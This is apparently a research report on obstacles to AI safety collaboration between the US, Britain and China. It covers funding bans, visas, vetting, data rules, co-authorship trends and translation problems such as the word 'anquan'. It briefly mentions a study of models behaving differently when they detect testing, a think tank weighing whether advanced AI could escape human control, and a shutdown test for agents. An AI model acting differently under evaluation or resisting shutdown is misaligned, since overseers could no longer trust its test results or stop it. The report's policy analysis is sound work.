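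Earlier versions of the U.S.-China science and technology agreement also covered universities and students, while the new one covers only work between governments. *The U.S.-China Science and Technology Cooperation Agreement Is Not Yet Obsolete*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes two other changes the United States wanted. Neither government may arbitrarily detain visiting scientists or stop them from leaving, and a new annex covers sharing government data.

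A Berkeley professor has never needed the agreement to write a paper with a colleague at Tsinghua. But a joint test between a Chinese state laboratory and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models for the US government, would be the kind of official work the agreement covers, except that it concerns AI. The State Department said the agreement "does not facilitate the development" of critical technologies. One could argue that testing a model for dangerous behaviour isn't development, but a cautious government lawyer probably wouldn't rely on that argument.

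Distrust explains the new scope fairly well, since only the harmless subjects remained. American critics also had specific complaints. The Congressional Research Service notes that US officials in 2017 identified over 400 Chinese patents that came from projects under the agreement and brought no commercial benefit to the United States.

### American research money

The Pentagon funds a lot of university research, and Congress has used that money to discourage work with China. The 2025 defence act bars Pentagon funding for universities that do fundamental research with institutions on the "Section 1286 list", according to AAU, an association of American research universities. The list names foreign institutions that the Pentagon accuses of problematic activities. The 2026 act extended the restriction by a year but let the Pentagon grant waivers case by case, according to the American Institute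 of Physics (AIP).

In July 2026 the Pentagon added Fudan University and Shanghai Jiao Tong University to its list, which then had 130 institutions, 88 of them Chinese. Zhou Mi, a researcher at a Chinese government academy, told China Daily that the list now reached beyond universities traditionally associated with China's defence sector (*US urged to end research cooperation curbs*, 2026).

The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the basic research at American universities, proposed a broader rule that month. It had previously decided case by case whether a partnership's risks were manageable, according to Quaggin (2026), in *US National Science Foundation to ban projects with flagged Chinese institutions*. NSF's *Prohibition on Collaborations with Restricted Entities*, a letter to researchers dated 8 July, instead announced a ban on using NSF money for research with an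 organisation on various US restriction lists, or with anyone who works for one. Senior researchers on an NSF grant also couldn't hold a post at a listed organisation or accept its research funding during the grant. They and their universities would have to certify all this when they applied.

Suppose a professor in California has an NSF grant to study deception in language models and wants to work with someone at BAAI, the Beijing academy on the Commerce Department's Entity List. The professor would have to leave that person out of the funded project. The letter doesn't forbid a separate project without NSF money. But the professor's students and computers may depend on the grant, and it would be hard to certify that the grant hadn't supported the second project.

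Science magazine described the proposal as a ban on work between every NSF-funded scientist and "nearly all Chinese research institutions", in an extract posted as the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New NSF Policy Would Ban Most Collaborations With Chinese Scientists*. The letter is narrower and bans collaboration only on NSF-funded research. Tsinghua was also not on the lists in July, according to 华侨网's *损人不利己！美国NSF推新规，“几乎要全面禁止与中国科学家合作* (2026), a Chinese summary of the magazine's report. But Inside Higher Ed's *NSF Won’t Fund Research Involving Chinese Scientists* (2026) names Nanjing University and the University of Science and Technology of China among those listed, so the rule would still exclude many strong AI departments.

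Nobody had defined "collaboration", and according to 华侨网, research advocates wanted to know whether it covered a conversation at a conference, or a shared byline on a paper whose authors had done their parts independently. Other agencies already seemed to be monitoring co-authorship. *Science agencies reportedly restricting international collaboration* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) described reports that the National Institutes of Health (NIH) was telling researchers to ask permission before publishing with anyone at a foreign institution. If that is right, an American medical researcher would need permission to publish with a colleague in London as well as one in Shanghai.

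Supporters of the NSF ban see it as a matter of how to spend public money. John Moolenaar (2026), who chairs the House Select Committee on China, called it "commonsense" not to fund work with Chinese organisations that threaten national security or abuse human rights. *正听丨NSF涉华实体禁令严重损害中美科技合作* (胡, 2026), published in a state science newspaper, makes the main Chinese objection, which is that the US government drew up the lists used for the ban for other purposes. The Entity List restricts exports, and American export rules exempt published basic research. Another list keeps companies out of the Pentagon's supply chain.

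The objection is correct about the lists, but a funder can set stricter conditions than the law does. The lists also create a practical problem, which NeurIPS ran into in March. An organisation can be on a trade list for reasons unrelated to a scientist's planned project, and the scientist has no way to contest this.

By December the ban was still only a proposal, although NSF had planned to bring it in on 1 October. *Research Groups Urge NSF to Refine International Collaboration Restrictions* (McKenzie, 2026) reported that NSF had dropped some of its most controversial ideas on grants and was proposing a "watered-down version", which research groups still thought would discourage useful partnerships. Researchers had by then spent five months without knowing what the rule would be. The University of Rochester had told its NSF-funded researchers to review their planned collaborations, even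 though the policy was not in effect. Some of them may have dropped a Chinese partner because of a rule that NSF may never adopt in its original form.

Congress may go further. One of Moolenaar's bills would have made grant applicants disclose collaborations from the past five years with researchers at institutions in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, AIP reported. AAU opposed it, and Congress left it out of the 2026 defence act. In May 2026 Moolenaar introduced the *Securing Innovation and Research from Adversaries Act* (2026), which would stop researchers from using research awards from any federal agency to collaborate with a listed organisation.

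### Visas

Visa rules restrict individuals rather than projects. In 2020 President Trump barred Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions that support "military-civil fusion", China's policy of using civilian technology for its armed forces. Consular officers check where each applicant has studied or worked. Simon and Wagner (2025), in *U.S.–China Scientific Collaboration at a Crossroads*, write that the US government treated seven universities associated with defence as off limits.

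Simon and Wagner report that the number of new Chinese graduate students in sensitive technical fields fell from over 30,000 a year in the early 2010s to fewer than 20,000 in 2023. The 2020 visa ban can't explain all of that fall, because the comparison starts years earlier and spans the pandemic. Simon and Wagner also favour more engagement with China, as does the Quincy Institute, which published their paper.

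American policy on Chinese students changed quickly in 2025. The State Department threatened to "aggressively revoke" their visas, but in August Trump said that 600,000 Chinese students would be welcome. A student choosing where to spend five years on a doctorate might reasonably prefer a country with a more predictable visa policy.

In 2023, about 124,350 Chinese graduate students were in the United States, but only 469 Americans were reported to be studying in China, according to the Congressional Research Service. American visa rules therefore affect the main way researchers from the two countries get to know each other.

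### British vetting

Britain's Foreign Office checks foreign researchers through the Academic Technology Approval Scheme (ATAS). The scheme began in 2007 for postgraduate students in subjects that might help a foreign weapons programme, and the government extended it to researchers in 2021. The subjects include AI. A Chinese scientist who wants to join a laboratory in Cambridge must describe the planned research and get a certificate before applying for a visa. Americans, EU citizens and people from a few other friendly countries don't need one.

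The Guardian reported in 2023 that the Foreign Office had turned down 1,104 scientists and postgraduate students under the scheme in 2022, up from 128 in 2020. Part of the increase must come from the scheme's extension to researchers, so it is not a reliable measure of growing suspicion.

A British professor who wants to write a paper with someone in Beijing mostly faces guidance rather than a ban. Government advice called Trusted Research asks academics to find out who their partners are and what they might do with the results. Bucknall and colleagues describe guidance of this kind as covering both the subject of the research, including whether someone could misuse the findings, and its conditions, such as a partner's military links. Export-control law can require a licence for some sensitive software or technical information, but the university decides on ordinary open research. British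 researchers therefore have more freedom than Americans would have under the NSF's proposed ban, though a cautious university can still refuse permission.

### China's own limits

Chinese universities generally expect staff to get approval for trips abroad. In early 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, fearing that they might reveal secrets or that the Americans might detain them as bargaining chips. Those who went anyway had to report their plans beforehand and describe their meetings afterwards. An American host would therefore have good reason to be careful about what to tell such a visitor, and the same worry leads American officials to restrict visas.

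China also controls data, and CSIS notes that working with data there has become more difficult since the Data Security Law of 2021. Anyone sending "important data" abroad must first pass a government security assessment. In March 2024 the regulator made an exception for data from academic cooperation, provided it contains no important data or personal information.

A joint safety test might or might not qualify. If researchers in Shanghai wrote 500 trick questions and recorded a model's answers, they could probably send the file to London. Real conversations between a chatbot and its Chinese users would be more useful for learning how models fail in practice, but they are full of personal information. Records of how to make a Chinese model attack a power station might count as important data. The researchers would have to ask an official to decide whether the file is harmless, and the official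 would have little to gain from approving it.

### Fear among scientists of Chinese descent

The rules also affect people who follow them. In November 2018 the US Justice Department launched the China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage. Simon and Wagner write that the initiative focused heavily on universities, and that many cases concerned errors in grant paperwork rather than stolen technology. The department ended it in 2022 after widespread criticism.

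For *Caught in the Crossfire*, Yu Xie of Princeton University and colleagues surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese origin at American universities between December 2021 and March 2022. Of these, 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers and 61% had thought about leaving the United States. Among those who had held federal grants, 45% wanted to avoid applying for more. The survey went out through an advocacy group for Asian American scholars, so frightened people may have been more likely to answer, but even half these percentages would represent a lot of scientists.

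Two studies looked at what scientists did, which is harder to exaggerate than what they say. Ruixue Jia, Margaret Roberts and colleagues studied the NIH's investigations of researchers with foreign ties, which began in 2018. Using the publications of more than 113,000 people from 2010 to 2021, they compared American scientists who had worked with colleagues in China with those who had worked with colleagues in other countries. After the investigations began, the first group became less productive relative to the second, especially when the team accounted for how often papers were cited. The design is good because anything that disrupted all international work, such as the pandemic, should have affected both groups. But these were life scientists, and AI researchers depend much less on the NIH.

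*Building a Wall Around Science*, by Robert Flynn, Britta Glennon and colleagues, used a similar before-and-after comparison. It found that between 2016 and 2019, ethnically Chinese graduate students became 16% less likely to choose an American doctoral programme, and those who did choose one became 4% less likely to stay in the country afterwards. Many went to other English-speaking countries instead, so Britain may have gained from America's hostility. The study also linked anti-Chinese feeling in the United States to a 2% to 6% fall in the productivity of ethnically Chinese scientists there.

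These effects are moderate, and smaller than one might expect from the survey alone. A scientist who feels unsafe often keeps working, perhaps on a different subject or with a different partner. Such changes matter for AI safety because ethnically Chinese scientists in America are unusually well placed to work with both countries, and a project with China is an obvious one for them to give up.

### Thirty years of AI papers

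*Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research* (Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel, 2026) examined almost two million AI papers published between 1990 and 2021, along with later papers that cited them. For each year and each pair of countries, the study counted joint papers and how often each country's papers cited the other's.

Raw counts of joint papers can mislead, because countries with many papers tend to have many joint ones. In 2021, Italian researchers wrote 198 AI papers with French researchers, and Tunisian researchers wrote 52. But papers with France made up almost 15% of Tunisia's international collaborations and about 5% of Italy's.

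To deal with this, Gallo and colleagues asked how many joint papers each pair would have if countries chose their partners at random. A computer model kept each country's number of partner countries and number of joint papers the same, on average, but scrambled who worked with whom. It produced 500 random versions of the world for each year. The average across the 500 is the expected number of joint papers for a pair. They then calculated

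*z* = (observed − expected) / *σ*

where *σ* (the standard deviation) measures how much the number varied between the random versions. A positive *z* means that two countries work together more than chance would predict, and a negative one means less.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how two countries can write more papers together even as their collaboration falls relative to the expected level. In this example, China's expected share of America's joint papers equals its share of all available foreign co-authorships.

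| | Earlier year | Later year |
|---|---|---|
| US papers with foreign co-authors | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| China's share of foreign co-authorships on offer | 10% | 30% |
| Expected US-China papers | 100 | 900 |
| Observed US-China papers | 90 | 600 |
| Observed as a share of expected | 90% | 67% |

Joint papers have risen almost sevenfold to a record, but American researchers now work with Chinese researchers a third less than they would if they chose partners at random. If the standard deviation (*σ*) were 20 in the earlier year and 150 in the later one, the z-score (*z*) would have fallen from −0.5 to −2.

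Since 2008 the United States and China have had more joint AI papers, and cited each other more, than any other pair of countries. Both numbers kept rising, but the numbers expected from a random comparison rose faster. Gallo and colleagues found that this gap had been widening since the 2000s for both joint papers and citations. Two other ways of generating the random comparison gave much the same result.

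Researchers describe the United States and China as poles around which other countries cluster. From 2017 to 2021, the United States had unusually strong ties with 46 countries across several continents, while China had such ties with 17, mostly neighbours or long-standing partners such as Pakistan.

The "expected" level of collaboration is what would occur if researchers chose partners at random, which isn't necessarily desirable. This baseline ignores distance, language and existing relationships, so it is unsurprising that Americans work with Chinese colleagues less than it predicts. The widening of the gap is more informative, because the distance between the countries hasn't changed. But China's international research grew very fast, and working relationships between laboratories take years to form, so the gap would probably have widened somewhat even if nobody on either side had turned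 away from the other.

### Where Britain stands

Britain, the third-largest producer of AI papers, has moved towards the United States and away from China by both measures, as has Germany. France, Italy, the Netherlands, Canada, Japan and Israel have moved closer to both the United States and China.

British scientists' choice of partners gives some support to the Chinese experts who told interviewers in 2024 that Britain was on the American side, though those experts were talking about politics. Alliance with the United States can't be the whole reason for that choice, because Canada and Japan are allies too. If ties to both sides make a country a good mediator, as Gallo and colleagues suggest when they call such countries bridges, then Canada and Japan have a better scientific claim to the role than Britain.

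Britain has other qualifications, such as a well-staffed institute that tests models. The study also covers AI as a whole rather than safety specifically, and moving away from China in this sense doesn't mean that British and Chinese researchers wrote fewer papers together.

### AI safety papers

Bucknall and colleagues found that China passed Britain in 2017 as the main source of foreign co-authors on American safety papers, which looks more encouraging. But they don't compare each country's share of American papers with what the size of its AI research would predict. China's AI research had become so large that China could easily lead Britain and still fall below that prediction. In science as a whole, China had passed Britain as America's top partner two years earlier, according to CSIS, so safety research seems to have followed the general trend.

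Their method also counts a paper once for every foreign country among its authors. A paper with American, British and Chinese authors adds one to Britain's total and one to China's. The published shares therefore don't show how many papers had authors from all three countries. Papers with only British and Chinese authors aren't counted at all.

Most American safety papers had no foreign authors. Rules about China can't be the main reason, since those researchers were free to work with someone in Oxford or Toronto. Many of them presumably found suitable colleagues at their own institutions. A researcher in the San Francisco area can meet a large share of the field locally.

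### How much did the rules cause?

The rules can't have started the drift in AI research. Gallo and colleagues observed the drift from the 2000s onwards, but the China Initiative began in late 2018 and the visa ban in 2020. The NSF proposal came five years after their data on AI papers end. Britain extended ATAS to researchers in May 2021, long after British researchers had started moving away from China.

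The rules more plausibly explain part of what happened after 2017. Simon and Wagner report that American and Chinese scientists in all fields wrote about 55,000 papers together that year and about 45,000 in 2022. From 2017 to 2024 their joint output fell by nearly 20%, while papers by American and EU authors rose by 21%. If US-China papers had kept pace with US-EU ones, there would have been about 50% more of them in 2024 (121 ÷ 80 ≈ 1.5). American policy probably accounts for no more than that shortfall, which also includes the effects of everything else peculiar to China, such as borders that stayed closed until January 2023.

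Papers take a year or more to write and publish, so a campaign launched in November 2018 could hardly have reduced the number published earlier that year. Relations were already worsening, and scientists may have reacted to the general mood before there were any rules.

The pattern across subjects fits a security explanation fairly well. Joint papers on genetic epidemiology rose by 78% over a decade, while those on "advanced neural network applications" fell by 54%. But joint papers on a method of treating water, which poses no obvious military danger, also fell by 46%. Simon and Wagner point out that several of the shrinking topics matched Chinese industrial priorities, so Chinese researchers' own choices may have played a part. Some topics also go out of fashion. Joint papers on topic modelling, an older technique for sorting documents by theme, fell by 51%, perhaps because researchers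 had moved on to large language models. To judge how much of the decline was due to fashion, one would need to know how much the same topics shrank among Americans working without Chinese co-authors.

The steep fall in neural network papers can be consistent with the steady growth that Gallo and colleagues found in joint AI papers, because the first figure covers a narrow topic and the second covers the whole field up to 2021.

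China's growing research system is the strongest rival explanation. According to Simon and Wagner, more than 35% of Chinese papers had a foreign co-author in 2000, but fewer than 18% did by 2023. A doctoral student in Beijing who once needed an American professor's help may now find a better-equipped expert nearby, so the share could fall without any hostility.

Yet domestic growth explains the fall in joint papers better than it explains the two poles. Gallo and colleagues compared countries by their international papers only, so a Chinese laboratory that stops working with all foreigners lowers both the expected and the observed number of US-China papers. The gap between them widens only if Chinese researchers who collaborate internationally choose American partners less often than expected from the number of Americans, or if Americans do the same with Chinese partners. Domestic growth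 could still matter indirectly, if Chinese scientists no longer needed the particular help that Americans used to provide.

Some of the fall in joint papers may reflect changes in listed affiliations rather than in who works together. A paper by one scientist with posts at both Stanford and Tsinghua can count as a US-China collaboration. After the investigations began, a second affiliation in China became a liability, and anyone who dropped it removed a joint paper from the statistics while still working with the same people. The count also rises without new collaboration when a Chinese scientist moves from California to Shanghai and keeps writing with former colleagues, because their papers then count as international.

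Company secrecy came too late to explain the trend up to 2021, but it probably matters now. OpenAI published no details of GPT-4's design or training data in 2023, and in 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind was holding back some strategically important papers for six months. Outsiders of any nationality can't co-author work that a company keeps to itself. A count of joint papers from 2022 to 2026 might well show a further decline even if no government had changed its rules. Comparing universities with companies could help separate the two causes, since research-security rules mostly affect universities and trade secrets mostly affect companies.

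## Language and culture: who reads whom, and what words mean

Experts interviewed in 2024 warned that language was isolating groups of AI experts from one another. More recent evidence suggests that only one side is badly informed. Chinese specialists read a great deal of Western work on AI safety, but few people in the United States or Britain follow work published in Chinese.

### What Chinese readers get

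For *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (AI Frontiers, 2026), Calvin Duff collected 61 articles and posts from mainland China about four Western essays that predict AI will far surpass human abilities within a few years. Two of the essays, the scenario "AI 2027" and Dario Amodei's "The Adolescence of Technology", each attracted more than 20 Chinese articles. Duff thinks their total Chinese readership was probably over a million. AI Era, an account with millions of followers on the messaging app WeChat, summarised Amodei's essay the day after it came out.

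Duff found that 85% of the articles took no position on the essay they described. He calls the coverage serious and sympathetic, but a neutral summary shows only that the writer and readers could learn what Western authors fear, not that they agreed.

Chinese readers often saw altered versions of the essays. All four essays deal with rivalry between the United States and China, but only 43% of the Chinese articles about them mentioned it, and only 18% of those about Amodei's essay did. One translation replaced "CCP" (Chinese Communist Party) with "large state entities". Wall Street News, a Chinese financial site, published an almost complete translation but left out the paragraph that singled out the Party as a threat. The originals are freely accessible in China and some articles discussed the rivalry openly, so Duff thinks writers and editors probably made these cuts themselves. Some writers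 may also have thought their readers cared more about technology than geopolitics.

An engineer in Shanghai who read only the Wall Street News version would know Amodei's fears about AI well, but would not know that he counts the Chinese state among the dangers. An American who had also read Amodei might meet this engineer and not realise that they had read different versions of the essay.

Chinese safety researchers seem to follow Western work closely. In July 2026 the host of The Cognitive Revolution attended the launch of an AI safety hub at Tsinghua University. In their slides, the researchers credited earlier work by METR and Apollo Research, which test AI models, and by Britain's AI Security Institute. Speakers said they wanted to match Constellation in Berkeley and LISA in London, two centres where safety researchers share offices. The host also learned that a large Chinese technology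 company has an AI agent that reads American discussions of AI safety and reports on them every day.

Official and academic readers also follow new publications closely. Liu and Yuan summarised the 2026 International AI Safety Report for a Fudan University research centre in the same month it appeared (*Bengio Leads 2026 International AI Safety Report*, 2026).

### What English readers miss

The podcast's producers searched in English and Chinese for English-language coverage of the Tsinghua launch and found none. The only written source was the university's announcement in Chinese. This is only one example, but Tsinghua is among China's best universities, and the hub is looking for foreign visitors.

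Foreigners also have much more Chinese safety research to read than they did three years ago. Concordia AI, a safety organisation in Beijing, keeps a database of Chinese papers on the safety of advanced AI. Its report *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) gives the early figures, and EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) gives later ones from Concordia's 2026 report.

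| Period | Chinese safety papers a month |
|---|---|
| April to October 2023 | 6 on average |
| November 2023 to April 2024 | Nearly 15 on average |
| June 2025 | About 36 |
| April 2026 | 57 |

The Cognitive Revolution described China's 2023 output of AI safety papers as a couple a month, which is too low for the months that Concordia's 2024 report covers. The increase since then is about tenfold. Concordia counts both preprints and published papers, and requires a substantial contribution from Chinese authors. In 2024 it left out safety research on smaller models, so the true total was higher. Concordia may also have changed its criteria since, which would affect the comparison.

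Many Chinese AI safety papers are in English, including *Evaluation Faking*, a study of whether models behave differently when they detect that they are being tested. Language therefore can't be the main reason that foreigners overlook these papers. The language barrier matters more for government standards, officials' speeches, university announcements and debates on Chinese social media.

English readers depend on a few translators for material available only in Chinese, but an American could keep up through them without knowing the language. Jeffrey Ding's newsletter ChinAI lets its readers vote on what he translates next, so they mostly get what they already know to ask for. Stanford's DigiChina project and CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translate policy documents. Concordia AI's English newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, came out about every two weeks in autumn 2026.

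Many people evidently don't read Chinese documents on AI risks. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia said on the Carnegie Council podcast *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) that some influential voices had argued that China didn't care about these risks. Concordia wants more international cooperation, so it has a reason to pick out encouraging documents. But people who had read even a few of them could at least debate how much China cares.

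Sometimes a researcher in Beijing can learn little more about a Chinese model's safety than one in London, because the developer has not published test results for it in any language. SemiAnalysis, a research firm in California, examined 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies had released since 2021. Only 31 of them, or 3.6%, had published safety results that readers could match to a particular model, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). Nine had such results by the day of release. The companies may have run more tests in private.

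### Has machine translation closed the gap?

Nobody seems to have counted how often English safety papers cite work written in Chinese. Gallo and colleagues compared citations between countries, so a Tsinghua paper counts as Chinese in their data whether it is written in English or Chinese.

No one has measured the effect of machine translation well either. The Tsinghua launch suggests that it solves only part of the problem. Anyone can now translate the university's announcement in seconds, but they first have to know it exists. The Chinese company solves that problem by having an AI agent report daily on American safety debates. American organisations could easily do the same for Chinese sources, but The Cognitive Revolution's host knew of few that had.

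Conversation is harder than reading. The host relied on simultaneous interpretation through an earpiece at the Chinese events he attended. He could follow the broad themes of panel discussions, but after one panel he had little idea what the speakers had said. If interpretation loses the details, a foreign listener could easily mistake the loss for a cultural trait and conclude that Chinese experts like to speak in generalities.

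### One word, two meanings

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security", which English-speaking specialists distinguish, as Concordia's 2024 report explains. Safety means preventing an AI system from causing harm, through accidents or misuse, while security means protecting the system from attack or theft.

Translators have rendered *anquan* differently. DigiChina's *Key Chinese Think Tank's "AI Security White Paper" (Excerpts)* (2019) chose "security". Yet a passage on the word's implications for AI begins with Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics and goes on to Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk, so it was at least partly about what English speakers call AI safety. Someone searching for Chinese views on "AI safety" could have missed it. In ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*, Ding used both words with a slash. The slash is ugly, but it lets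 readers see that he had a choice, which they can't see when a translation program picks one word.

Chinese readers face a similar problem with English terms. When Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, English speakers could see from the new name that its priorities might have changed, but a Chinese translator could have used the same name before and after.

The ambiguity matters most in slogans, which experienced readers of Chinese policy interpret differently. Chinese leaders have said for years that AI should be *anquan*, reliable and controllable. In *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, Sheehan (2024) thought the context pointed to national security and China's control over its own technology, not to how safely the systems behave. In *AI Safety in China #20*, Concordia took the same slogan, which appeared in an essay on national security, as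 a sign of concern about losing control of AI. Kimmel, the former diplomat, thought Xi's phrase "secure and controllable" could have either meaning.

| Word | If the aim is to protect people | If the aim is to protect the state |
|---|---|---|
| *Anquan* | The model does not injure, deceive or defraud anyone | Foreigners can't break into the model, and it doesn't produce banned political content |
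| Reliable | The model gives correct answers and works in an emergency | A foreign government can't cut off the chips and software it needs |
| Controllable | An operator can stop the model at any time | China controls the technology |

The right-hand column is plausible. A Chinese standard for generative AI that CSET translated requires assessing the supply chain for the hardware that models run on.

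The American and Chinese governments could sign a promise to keep their most advanced AI "safe, reliable and controllable" but understand those words differently. China might move its developers to Chinese chips, tighten its content filters and report that it had kept the promise. The United States might test whether operators can shut down an AI agent mid-task and report the same. Each government would find hardly any of the work it expected in the other's report, and might accuse the other of cheating even though both had acted in good faith.

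The two sides could avoid much of this by describing a test instead of using an adjective. For example, they might agree that before release a developer must show that an operator can stop an agent within 60 seconds, even if the agent has been instructed to finish its task. A translator is much less likely to get that wrong, and someone who tests models would write the requirement in a similar way.

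Context can often show what a vague sentence means, as Sheehan demonstrates with the Communist Party's July 2024 decision on supervising AI safety. The official English version called for "oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". Sheehan's more literal version has "supervision and regulation", which sounds stricter. Although the sentence appears in a section on national security, its subsection is about public emergencies rather than protecting the state, and it mentions AI after food, medicines and biological hazards. A different section covers AI-generated content. Sheehan concluded that the Party probably meant large-scale dangers to the public, though he couldn't tell which ones.

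The Chinese authorities now publish some important texts in English themselves, so foreigners can at least quote wording that Beijing has approved. The *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* from TC260, China's cybersecurity standards committee, has "safety" in its title but refers to "safety and security risks" in the text. The second version also came out in Chinese and English, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*.

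People who read the same text may still disagree on what its words mean. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed a set of safety commitments, published in Chinese and English. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reports that they closely mirror the commitments developers from around the world had made in Seoul that year. But China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) calls the pledge a perfect example of "imagined convergence", in which foreigners see their own concerns in a Chinese text. A better translation can't settle this disagreement, which is about what the companies will test for. The small number of published results slightly supports the sceptical view, although some of the 857 models came out before the pledge.

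### The argument that misunderstanding does more harm than disagreement

In 2020 Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Jess Whittlestone, Yang Liu, Yi Zeng and Zhe Liu, who worked at institutions in Cambridge and Beijing, argued that misunderstanding undermines trust between East and West more than people often suppose, and that real disagreement undermines it less. They published their paper in both English and Chinese.

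Their best-known example is China's 2017 plan for AI, which in one English translation aimed to make China "the world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030. Eric Schmidt, a former executive chairman of Google's parent company, told an audience that the Chinese planned to "dominate the industries of AI". Gabbott's *The Bumpy Road Toward Global AI Governance* reports that the former diplomat Fu Ying replied that China wanted to be a global centre, not the only one. Chinese has no equivalent of "a" and "the", so an English translator has to pick one. Schmidt's version was considerably more alarming than the Chinese wording justified, though Fu had an obvious interest in the milder reading, and a country that aims to be a leading centre of AI is still a rival.

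Privacy is another of their examples. In 2019 the Chinese government reportedly banned more than 100 apps for violating users' privacy, though many Westerners assume it lets companies collect whatever data they like. Gabbott points out that the United States has no federal law covering the privacy of all types of data. The two countries do differ on privacy, as Siddiqui and colleagues found, but the common explanation, that one culture values it and the other doesn't, is too simple.

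The argument's second part is that people can cooperate without agreeing on principles. Judges with different theories of law often agree on a verdict, which legal scholars call an incompletely theorised agreement. Buddhists and Western liberals can support the same human rights for different reasons. On this view, a Chinese official who wants to preserve social order and a British one who wants to protect individuals could require the same test of whether a chatbot helps people make poison.

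Critics of this approach say that a rule acceptable to everyone may be too vague to mean anything. Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues reply that a rule is stronger if several traditions support it. The critics are right about some rules, including the slogan about "controllable" AI. An easy way to check whether both sides agree on more than a rule's wording is to describe a particular model, ask each side separately whether it would break the rule, and compare their answers.

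The claim that misunderstanding matters more than disagreement is harder to accept, because the five give examples but don't measure either one. The claim also fits disputes over values better than disputes over interests. For example, China objects to American chip controls and the United States accuses Chinese companies of copying its models, and each side understands the other's complaint. Clearer language could even make some agreements harder to reach, because diplomats sometimes choose a vague phrase knowing they would disagree about a precise one.

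Their case is stronger for scientists than for governments. They point out that two academics can work together productively even if each strongly criticises the other's government.

### Differences that translation won't remove

In China, content control is officially part of AI safety. CSET translated a draft national standard, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, and found that it deals mainly with content the Communist Party finds objectionable, including pornography, hate speech, defamation and criticism of the Party's monopoly on power. Western developers filter some of this content too, but not criticism of the ruling party. Sheehan notes that China's first AI regulations also required "safety/security evaluations", partly to stop the spread of politically sensitive material.

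China and the United Kingdom disagree about some of the values an AI model should follow, so a model that refuses to discuss Chinese politics could do well on a Chinese safety test and badly on a British test of honesty. To publish a single safety score, the two countries would have to settle which result was better. They could avoid this by testing the model together on cyberattacks and biological weapons, publishing those results separately, and leaving political content to each country. Shanghai AI Laboratory already has a test whose parts could be separated in this way. It covers both ordinary harmlessness and Chinese values such as harmony, according to Concordia's 2024 report. Some British researchers may still refuse to help a laboratory that also works on censorship, and their refusal would not be based on a misunderstanding.

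The countries also differ on what they regulate. Americans debating open-weight models tend to focus on how much harm the most malicious user could do with one. Chinese rules apply to the service a company offers to the public, according to The Cognitive Revolution. A Chinese company may therefore rely on a separate program that monitors conversations and cuts them off. If a British team tests the downloaded model and a Chinese team tests the app, they can get opposite results for what they both call the same model. The teams could quickly resolve the discrepancy if one asked the other what it had tested.

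The documented difference over extreme risks is mainly in how much priority they get. *AI Safety in China #24* reports that a major Chinese state-affiliated think tank accepted that very advanced AI could escape human control, but ranked this as a medium-to-low priority because it thought this was unlikely to happen soon. An expert quoted in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* contrasted Xi's July 2026 speech with a Western debate that emphasises existential risks. Yet Xi also told the conference that safeguards against "loss of control" must improve faster as AI advances. Some foreigners suspect that he meant the Party's control over people. The Cognitive Revolution's host thinks that is only part of the meaning, since Xi also called for keeping AI under human control.

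Chinese experts also disagree with one another. Sheehan reports that at a 2024 conference in Shanghai, Gao Wen of Peking University described human-level AI as a distant possibility, while Andrew Yao and Zhou Bowen wanted research to shift urgently towards safety. An American who shares Yao's view would agree with him more than with many American colleagues. But Chinese policy advisers also like to quote a Party saying, "failing to develop is the greatest threat to security", which implies that proposals to slow down AI are dangerous.

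### Disagreeing with one's own government

Criticizing the government is much riskier for scientists in China than in Britain or the United States. The omissions Duff found are consistent with this, and so is what a Chinese professor who has published a lot on AI safety told the host of The Cognitive Revolution. He said that he and his colleagues didn't really read "AI 2027", a scenario that describes a race between the United States and China, because it was "too political".

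People who avoid a subject because it could end their careers may still hold strong opinions about it, so it would be a mistake to call this a cultural preference for agreement. A Chinese co-author who asks to remove a sentence about the Communist Party, for example, may not think it is false. Co-authors can often deal with this by keeping politics out of a technical paper, as most technical papers do anyway. That is harder in a paper on how governments might misuse AI, and some British or American authors will reasonably decide that such a paper isn't worth writing without the sentence.

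Americans also avoid some subjects, though usually for different reasons. Ethnically Chinese scientists in the United States have become wary of grants and foreign partners, and company employees can't discuss unreleased models. A Chinese visitor who met only these people might conclude that Americans in general are secretive.

### Manners, Confucius and other weak explanations

Claims about how Chinese and Western scientists behave in meetings have the least evidence. The same professor was surprised to hear that Americans talk over lunch about their "p(doom)", a personal estimate of the chance that AI causes a catastrophe. He and his colleagues don't do this. The host takes it as a real difference and may be right, but he was comparing a Chinese professor with a particular set of people around San Francisco, and plenty of American professors would have been surprised too.

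Chinese AI safety researchers may seem cautious to an American activist mainly because they are professors. In the United States, much early safety research came from small non-profits, whose founders were often eccentric and didn't mind sounding strange. In China it comes mostly from universities. EconoTimes reports that 20 of the 28 main Chinese research groups in Concordia's 2026 report were at universities. Foreign non-profits can't simply fund independent groups there, because Chinese law requires them to register an office or work through a Chinese partner.

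Confucian philosophy is another popular explanation. Sarah Bosscha, who compares European and Chinese AI laws, told Gabbott that the biggest difference between them was the Confucian value of "harmony", which puts a person's duties to the community first. But Joseph Chan of the University of Hong Kong has argued that Confucian thought can support human rights, and the Universal Declaration of Human Rights also mentions duties to the community.

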